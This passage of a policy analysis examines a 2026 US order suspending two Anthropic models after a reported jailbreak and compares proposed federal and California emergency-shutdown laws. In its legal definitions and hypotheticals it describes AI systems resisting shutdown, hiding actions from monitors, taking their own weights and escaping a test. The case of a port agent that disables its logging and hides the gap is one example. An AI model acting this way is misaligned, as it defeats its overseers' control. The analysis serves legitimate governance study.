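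Kessler told Congress in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. Is-informed letters from BIS do not require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. This does not explain how the two models came to count as an emerging technology. Without that classification, the order would have to rest on the military-intelligence rule, which concerns a short list of countries, but the order also covered Canadian programmers and British civil servants.

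### Whether using a model remotely is an export

When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the model runs in a data centre and sends back text. The user never receives the weights, source code or anything else they could use to run the model independently. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, expresses doubt that the law covers such an exchange.

Under the regulations, an ordinary export means sending or taking an item out of the United States. A "deemed export" means releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the law treats as a shipment to that person's home country. Foreign persons include engineers on temporary work visas but not permanent residents. In 2016 BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In three advisory opinions,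 from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown points out that the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, remote access begins to look like a gradual release of the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, but the regulations still exclude that version from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation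 should not make a chatbot's reply a controlled release.

Under another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, each answer is a potential export. An answer containing information necessary to build a controlled item would itself be technology, and the user would certainly have received it. This could cover a working cyber weapon, but it would not easily justify banning a Canadian lawyer from using the models to summarise a contract. Lutnick's letter did not use this theory, since it restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item they might help build.

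The critics have the better argument about ordinary users, but Commerce's position is much stronger for Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom work directly with the weights. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give BIS explicit power over remote use, which suggests that its sponsors did not think existing law was sufficient.

No court has decided whether the government had the authority to issue the order. Legion, an American legal-technology company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that it did not. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future order could also end before a judge rules on it, so Commerce can keep issuing short orders even though its authority to do so is doubtful.

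### The order and the six parts of a trigger

The softer measure was voluntary pre-release testing, on which Anthropic had worked with the US government for nearly two years. Before the launch, government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the release. On 2 June President Trump had ordered officials to create a voluntary review framework, but it was not due until August, so Anthropic could not have broken its terms.

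It is less clear whether officials tried persuasion after they learned of the jailbreak. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported that Anthropic had "brushed off" White House concerns about the safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and called the order a misunderstanding. Both accounts could be true if officials raised the matter informally and the company thought it minor. The four House members asked whether anyone had invited Anthropic to pause or repair the model first. Export-control law has no failure test, which would have required Commerce to establish the answer before it acted.

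It contains a risk test, the "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence, but the letter gave no explanation of how Fable 5 met it. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, Chinese intelligence officers could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

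Officials could reasonably have worried that a jailbreak that exposes simple flaws today might expose serious ones after another week's work, but they have not published an evaluation showing this. Kessler said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the finding makes it harder to see why the original ones were unacceptable.

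Commerce had almost no procedural duties. Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect, and its customers had no say at any stage. Commerce did not have to estimate what a shutdown would cost customers, and it published no estimate. The EU usually allows ten working days for a response, a period that would have ended on 26 June, the day Commerce began to ease the order. Unless the case was too urgent to wait, much of the argument could therefore have taken place while Fable 5 was still online.

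The order suited the danger poorly because Commerce's power covers exports, so the order restricted users by nationality. The reported problem was a weakness in a safeguard, which an American criminal could exploit as easily as a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to tell which users were American, every one of them could still have exploited the weakness. It could not, so the ban in effect covered all users.

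### What ended it

The first letter had no expiry date and stayed in force until BIS changed or withdrew it. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick said only that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain partners. In his letter of 30 June, he cited commitments Anthropic had made to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on the release of its current and future models, and to report malicious activity.

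Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company concedes that it interrupts more harmless coding work as well. It made four broader promises on the day the controls ended:

- Government testers will get expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its threat reports before publishing them.
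- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard for security and testing.

Anthropic is also drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much a technique lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, judging by Anthropic's evidence. A published scale of this kind could become a proper risk test if the government adopted it and someone other than the affected developer did the scoring.

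The withdrawal letter came closer to a last-resort trigger than the original order did. It lets Commerce reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The second condition is a failure test, since Anthropic may face compulsion if it breaks its promises. But the first allows Commerce to act even if Anthropic keeps them all. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, complains that the letter also gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the detailed terms are secret.

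### Who lost access

Every customer lost both models, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software had to find each connection to it and switch to another model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that some might not know which of their tools called the model automatically. Legion, a customer that sued the US, said in its court filing that it had instantly lost the latest tool at the centre of its development work, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", but no court tested that claim.

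Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the models they had helped to build. The letter of 26 June let them return to Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, which they could not legally use for another four days.

The order also covered foreign testers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to examine Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, would have needed a licence to examine them again. Some of the partners using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems waited longer than others to regain access, because the June exemption covered only a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. By the end of the ban, more than 100 security researchers had publicly objected that it was hampering legitimate defensive work (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), but nobody seems to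 have counted the flaws that went unrepaired.

There is no good figure for the financial losses either. Anthropic listed the June restrictions as a business risk in its share prospectus and warned that similar action could happen again, but Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported no amount lost. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that lifting the ban raised its pessimistic valuation of Anthropic from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its central valuation stayed near $1.1 trillion. These modelled valuations measure expectations about the company rather than lost sales.

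### OpenAI's limited release

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, before it launched. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to do this. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

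OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback. The model had not crossed the "critical" threshold for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework, so the government's request went further than the company's rules required. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. The company had accepted a short delay because it considered this the surest way to a wide release in the following weeks.

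The Commerce order probably made refusal less attractive to OpenAI, but it was probably not the only reason the company consented. The request came within two weeks of the order, and Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, two days before the preview. But Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic shut its models down.

### Acting fast with a blunt tool

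The government's best argument is that waiting could allow irreversible harm. A serious jailbreak can spread online within hours, and the theft of a database can't be undone. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out this argument in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: if officials think foreigners could gain dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, remarked that a company that calls its product a munition should expect a government to believe it, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

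That argument supports a short order better than an open-ended one. Suppose a shutdown does 10 units of harm a day and a real jailbreak would do 100. If officials put the chance that the jailbreak is real at 20%, the expected harm of leaving the model online is 20 units a day, so they should shut it down. Suppose tests over a weekend then show that older models can do the same things, and the chance drops to 5%. The expected harm is now 5 units a day, half that of the shutdown. An order that lapsed after 72 hours unless Commerce produced new evidence would have let officials act quickly and then made them repeat this calculation. Lutnick's letter had no such limit, so the burden of ending the shutdown fell on Anthropic.

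Reddie calls export controls a "blunt tool" for a service that people use remotely. Other critics worry more about officials deciding who may be a customer. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school described the result as a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said it had no consistent rules or firm limits. An approved bank would get a better tool for repairing its systems than a rival not on the list. Without published criteria, the rival could not tell whether officials had found a security problem, had not reached its application or preferred someone else.

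Anthropic's history with the administration made that suspicion worse. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's actions retaliatory, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That litigation doesn't show that the June order was retaliation too. Officials also restricted OpenAI, with which they had no comparable dispute, though through a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received. With a published risk test, the government could also have shown that it applied the same standard to both companies.

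### The voluntary framework of August 2026

The framework that Trump ordered on 2 June was ready by its August deadline. It covers tests of whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Under the June order, a developer can work with officials to establish whether its model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give government testers access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners (Campus Technology, 2026, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*). The developer may also choose those partners with the government.

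The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and the benchmarks for that decision may be classified. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were unknown to the public and much of the industry. There is good reason to hide some test questions, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. That reason does not apply to the rules on who may take part, how long a review can last or what happens if the parties disagree.

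The June order sets no penalty for refusing a review and expressly rules out mandatory licences or permits for releasing models. Officials announced no penalty in August either. But in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The consequence of refusing therefore comes from outside the framework, through the export-control power that Commerce used in June.

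This threat is believable because Commerce has already carried it out once. It is less effective as an incentive, because restraint has to make regulation less likely, as it did for the credit card issuers Stango studied. Anthropic had given the government access before release and still had its models cut off three days after launch. A developer deciding whether to join the framework knows that refusing may bring a letter from Commerce, but has no assurance that joining will prevent one. Commerce could give that assurance by publishing a commitment not to restrict a model that has passed review unless new evidence shows a serious risk and the developer has had a chance to fix it.

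## American proposals for mandatory testing and emergency stops

No federal statute expressly allows an American official to stop a dangerous AI model. When the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used a law meant for exports. The following month, LawAI, a legal research group, argued that Congress should legislate as soon as possible. It said that even if the order was justified, officials had improvised it from powers not designed for frontier AI and had given the company no due process.

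Two bills reached the House of Representatives on 23 July. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after certain incidents. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make the largest developers publish safety plans and undergo audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". On 19 November two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act.

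The emergency powers differ in nearly every part:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | SAFE AI Act, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk test | A "covered incident" has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A "serious and immediate danger" |
| Failure test | None | Usually a chance to fix the problem first | Not in the announcement |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | Not in the announcement |
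| Possible orders | Any proportionate action, up to shutdown | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Stop the model |
| Consultation | Commerce secretary and director of national intelligence | Notice to the developer, unless too urgent | "Due process", without details |
| Cost duty | None for an order | None mentioned for an order | Not in the announcement |
| Appeal | Petition to the secretary, then a federal appeals court | Hearing, then federal courts | Not in the announcement |
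| Exit condition | None | 45 or 90 days, or earlier if the risk passes | Not in the announcement |
| Status | In committee | In committee; Trahan is revising it | Outline only |

### What counts as an emergency

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), unintended behaviour by an AI system is a covered incident if that behaviour kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds of covered incident require no harm. They occur when a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

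Read literally, that last category is very broad. A travel agent program that books the cheapest flight when its operator wanted the quickest has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a system that rewrites its safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission, but the list is not exhaustive. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, a limit missing from Britain's proposed shutdown clause.

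The test sensibly leaves out harm, because a model that deceives its monitors may be dangerous long before it hurts anyone. But the secretary still has to wait for some kind of incident. The emergency clause would not apply if a developer reported that its model could disable a city's water supply but had not tried to. Elsewhere the bill tells the secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities or return to an earlier version when there is "evidence of a credible risk". So companies might have to build these milder controls for use before an incident, but the secretary could order their use only after one.

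The bill may also miss the newest models. It covers a system whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, if a company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model released in June would be exempt until at least the following January because it earned nothing the year before, and its developer might have replaced it by then. The drafters probably meant a company's AI products as a whole, and the secretary could clarify this in the annual update to the definitions that the bill requires.

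The FRONTIER Act sets a much higher bar for harm but allows officials to act before any has occurred. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

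- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending", and the definition gives no period of days or weeks. It also excludes information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. The exclusion would therefore not protect a developer that used Anthropic's defence from June, that rival models could find the same software flaws. The developer could still argue that help from a rival's chatbot is "publicly available".

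The nonprofit Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which relies on independent verifiers, an idea Fathom developed. But it asked for more ways to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill lets the government fine companies that break its rules on safety plans and audits, but these fines don't require a company to fix a particular model, and the government can use its emergency power only once the danger is extreme. The bill therefore lacks several steps near the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

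The SAFE AI Act could fill that gap, depending on how it defines "serious". Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and the emergency power, but does not define "serious and immediate danger". If the final text uses a threshold well below 50 casualties, officials could stop a model that they could not stop under the FRONTIER Act. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording.

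### Cure, appeal and expiry

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a failure test. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary must normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The developer's failure to fix the model then justifies the order. The secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. This exception is sensible, but officials will be tempted to describe most dangers as imminent.

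A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new written finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the risk passes. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order.

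These limits might not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days, because a provisional order could have kept the models offline for two and a half times as long. But Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and Commerce would have had to defend its evidence.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't reply within five days, the petition is denied, so a company could lose it within a week without receiving any reasons. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions under which the secretary must lift them, so a developer that has repaired its system may still need a court ruling to get it back online.

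Both bills would enforce their orders with fines that accumulate daily, which avoids the weakness of the EU's one-off maximum. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act, or up to $600 million after 30 days. The FRONTIER Act would cap fines at $10 million per violation per day and make wilful defiance a crime.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to rule out improvised alternatives, but Commerce could still issue another export-control letter and say that its concern was diversion to foreign military intelligence rather than catastrophe. A court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason, and the 2018 export-control law gives it little room to do so.

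### One incident under two bills

Suppose a commercial AI agent books cargo for a large port. It switches off the software that logs its actions so it can work faster, then hides the gap in the logs from its developer's monitoring system. Staff notice after three days. Nobody is hurt, but the resulting delays cost $2 million. The developer earned several billion dollars from the agent last year.

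The Kill Switch Act would apply at once because the agent hid its actions from a monitoring mechanism, which is a covered incident whatever the damage. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order the developer to suspend the agent. It would be more proportionate to suspend it at that port only, unless the same fault was likely to appear elsewhere.

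The commerce secretary probably could not act under the FRONTIER Act, because a $2 million delay is far below the threshold. The secretary would need evidence that the same behaviour could soon contribute to a disaster, for instance because the agent also controlled the storage of explosive chemicals. The developer might still have to report the incident as a "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

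The results reverse if the problem appears before release. Suppose the developer finds during a structured test that its next model can disable the safety systems at most large ports. Its testers think an attack could do $3 billion of damage, and it plans to give the model internet access for internal work the next day. The Kill Switch Act does not apply, because nothing has happened outside the test and no customer has the model. But the commerce secretary could suspend the model's internal use under the FRONTIER Act if the evidence showed the risk was impending.

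July's attack on Hugging Face might fall outside both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. It began in an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), and the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion ceased to apply once the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. It would still have to show that the bill covers a model nobody outside OpenAI could use. The FRONTIER Act covers both internal use and unsupervised cyberattacks, but officials would need to show that damage above $1 billion, or more than 50 casualties, was in prospect.

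Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the sponsor's copy of the text is dated 13 July, before the disclosure. That timing may explain the exclusion. The exclusion has a legitimate purpose, since developers would test less if provoking bad behaviour in a laboratory could get their products shut down. Adding an exception for anything that reaches an outside computer would preserve that purpose and bring July's attack under the bill.

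### SB 53 and California's next step

California already has a frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, each large developer must publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, which the statute ties to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days according to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, an online comparison of European and American rules.

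Some of these incidents involve no catastrophe, such as a model escaping control and injuring somebody, or deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of disaster. But a report does not trigger a power to stop the model, because SB 53 does not expressly give any official that power. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes that an attorney general can often get an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, even when a statute does not mention one. The attorney general would have to persuade a judge, though, and a developer that had published its plan, followed it and reported on time would have a strong defence.

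California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 would add baseline safety standards, emergency shutdown and caps on AI self-improvement. The first two would address the weakness in SB 53, a disclosure law that a developer can comply with by publishing a bad plan. Unlike a shutdown power, a cap on self-improvement would bind developers before anything had gone wrong. Before any of this could take effect, the legislature would have to decide who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long.

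Federal law might obstruct a state shutdown power. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would cover much of SB 53. The bill does not list shutdown powers among the barred subjects, and its clause making the federal emergency procedure exclusive applies only to federal officials, so California could argue that it remained free to create its own shutdown power. Developers would reply that such a power is useless without the reporting that the bill would put under federal control.

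Trahan has since changed her position, releasing a new summary on 19 November under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise a federal minimum standard that states could exceed.

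A federal floor would keep SB 53 in force and leave room for California's recommendations. But a developer could then face two emergency regimes with different thresholds, and the less cautious government's decision to leave a model running would not bind the other. Industry wants a single set of rules. But states may be the only governments able to act for some time, since bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January must start again in the next. New York's frontier law takes effect that month, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

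### Mandates from the start

The American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require testing even without an emergency. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to every covered model before its release, and again after substantial changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to test the model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a model that had been switched off would stay off if the government did not respond.

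Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This argument is most convincing for biological and cyber weapons, where the best evidence of danger may be secret, and less convincing for ordinary updates to a model that has already passed testing.

Universal review would cause long delays. If developers released twenty covered models or major updates a year and each waited the full 30 days, customers would lose 600 model-days of access. The June order took two models offline for 18 days each, or 36 model-days, so officials would have to make about seventeen such mistakes a year before emergency orders took away more model-days than universal review. This comparison somewhat understates the case for universal review, because part of the 30 days could overlap with tests that developers run anyway, and customers can plan for a late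 release but not for software that disappears on a Friday night. It also leaves out the disasters that review is meant to prevent.

A better argument for early mandates is that an emergency power depends on information. The commerce secretary cannot make a written finding about a danger that nobody has looked for. The FRONTIER Act would make testing and reporting compulsory from the outset and reserve only suspension for emergencies. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verifier. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.

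The verifier's everyday standard is more doubtful. The verifier would check whether safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass easily, because the expected loss is $1 billion. If a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, it would reduce the expected loss by $500 million. The bill's standard, taken alone, would not require that safeguard because the model passes without it, whereas a rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable would. The bill's standard would also tolerate more danger as models became more useful.

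Mandatory reporting can backfire too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that a developer can reduce the number of reported escapes by training a model not to attempt them, or by inadvertently teaching it to try only when nobody is watching. Regulators would need their own tests to tell which had happened, which is another reason to pair reporting with outside evaluation.

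More sweeping plans would routinely require AI companies to get government permission to do business. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed federal charters for AI companies, with those worth $1 billion or more needing approval from Congress. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, but the framework does not define an "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, combined with an override of state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

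### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued since June 2026 that disclosure is no longer enough, and an essay of 30 November set out what should replace it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei wants developers to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent testers would examine models, with government authority to block unsafe ones, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.

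The waiting period would be mandatory rather than a last resort, and its effect would grow with the danger it is meant to control. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to produce each generation of models, or about three a year. A 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 195 days and cut the rate to just under two a year. If AI research agents shortened development to 30 days, the developer could produce twelve generations a year without the rule but only three or four with it. However fast the agents became, the wait would limit the developer to about five a year.

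That calculation assumes the wait stops all work on the next generation. A developer could continue that work using the previous model or human researchers, and might split one large advance into several small ones so that none counted as a powerful new model. The rule would need a good definition of "powerful new model" and inspectors who could see what a company's models were doing internally. The evaluators with employee-like access could serve as those inspectors.

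David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that established companies are asking for rules they can afford and newcomers cannot. An audit costs a large developer a tiny share of its revenue but may use up months of a small competitor's funding. A waiting period might also protect whoever is ahead when it begins, because rivals could not use their own new models to catch up quickly.

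Rules of this kind can exempt small companies. Anthropic's June policy framework would apply only to makers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Most start-ups would never reach either figure. A well-funded challenger could pass the research threshold before it had any sales, though a company with $1 billion for research can presumably pay for an audit. The waiting period would also apply to Anthropic, which says it has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

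Anthropic's own draft bill gives critics a better argument. Baker Botts describes an early, private version that the company shared with members of Congress. It would require testing, safety plans and outside evaluation from the start. But officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

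Anthropic lost two models without a hearing in June, so it has an obvious reason to want a judge involved. Independent review also protects against a government that favours some companies over others. But a company that warns of extreme danger and drafts a power this hard to use should expect suspicion, particularly as its bill would override some state laws. A fairer compromise would let Commerce suspend a model for a few days on its own authority and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. The November essay, which came after the firm's account, supports government power to block unsafe models, so Anthropic may accept something stronger than its draft.

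Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", says that slowing development is not enough. Amodei rejects a general pause because it would sacrifice benefits and might let authoritarian states build such systems first. A ban needs no failure test, but it needs a risk test that works before the forbidden system exists, because it would apply too late if officials could recognise an uncontrollable model only after it escaped control.

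## US compute controls that depend on official findings

A government can control the computing power behind an AI model, through the people who rent it or the chips themselves, without judging whether the model is dangerous. Two US measures include stricter controls that the government can use only after the commerce secretary has made certain findings. Executive Order 13984, on cloud computing, dates from January 2021, but the Commerce Department has never been able to use its stricter controls. The Chip Security Act, on exported AI chips, was close to a final vote in Congress in early December 2026.

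### Customer checks and special measures

President Trump signed the order on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It covers "infrastructure as a service", in which a company rents out processing power or storage and the customer chooses what software to run. Foreign hackers can rent an American server, attack from it, and destroy the evidence before investigators obtain it.

As a baseline, *Executive Order 13984* (2021) requires the Commerce Department to propose rules that make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would record each customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to log in. The department can exempt providers that follow good security practice.

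The "special measures" go further, allowing Commerce to ban cloud accounts linked to a particular foreign person or country, or to impose conditions on them. The secretary must first have reasonable grounds to conclude one of two things:

- A foreign country has a "significant number" of people who offer American cloud services that attackers use, or who obtain such services directly for attacks.
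- A foreign person, which can be a company, has an established pattern of doing either.

Before making a finding, the secretary must consult the secretaries of state, the treasury, defense and homeland security, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence.

Suppose a foreign reseller rents American servers to 10,000 customers, and attackers use 200 of the accounts. Commerce would have to consider how much of the reseller's business is legitimate and whether "actions short of" special measures would be enough. If the reseller closed the 200 accounts and the attacks stopped, a ban would be hard to justify. If attackers opened another 200 every month, Commerce would have good evidence that closing accounts did not work. The requirement is a weak failure test because the secretary has to consider milder action but does not have to try it.

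Oddly, the order requires even this consideration of alternatives only for a finding against a person who offers cloud services, such as a reseller. The factors it lists for a country are how attackers obtain services there, how much malicious activity comes from it, and how well it cooperates with American investigators, so the secretary can make a finding against a whole country without considering alternatives.

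When choosing a measure, the secretary must consider whether it would put American providers at a "significant competitive disadvantage", including through undue compliance costs, and whether it would seriously harm legitimate business involving the target. The secretary must also consider the effects on national security, foreign policy and law enforcement investigations. For example, investigators may sometimes prefer to watch an attacker's account rather than close it.

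### The banking model

The order closely follows Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counter-terrorism law passed after the September 2001 attacks. Section 311 lets the Treasury impose special measures when it has reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign bank, country, type of account or class of transactions is of "primary money laundering concern". The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* lists five such measures. The first four require American banks to keep records or collect information about owners and customers. The fifth bans or restricts the accounts that foreign banks hold at American banks. Foreign banks need these accounts to make payments in dollars.

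The Treasury may use the measures in any sequence, so it can impose a ban without first requiring record-keeping. It can impose a ban only by regulation. It can impose the other four measures by order, but an order lapses after 120 days unless the Treasury has made a rule to continue it. The cloud order has no equivalent time limit.

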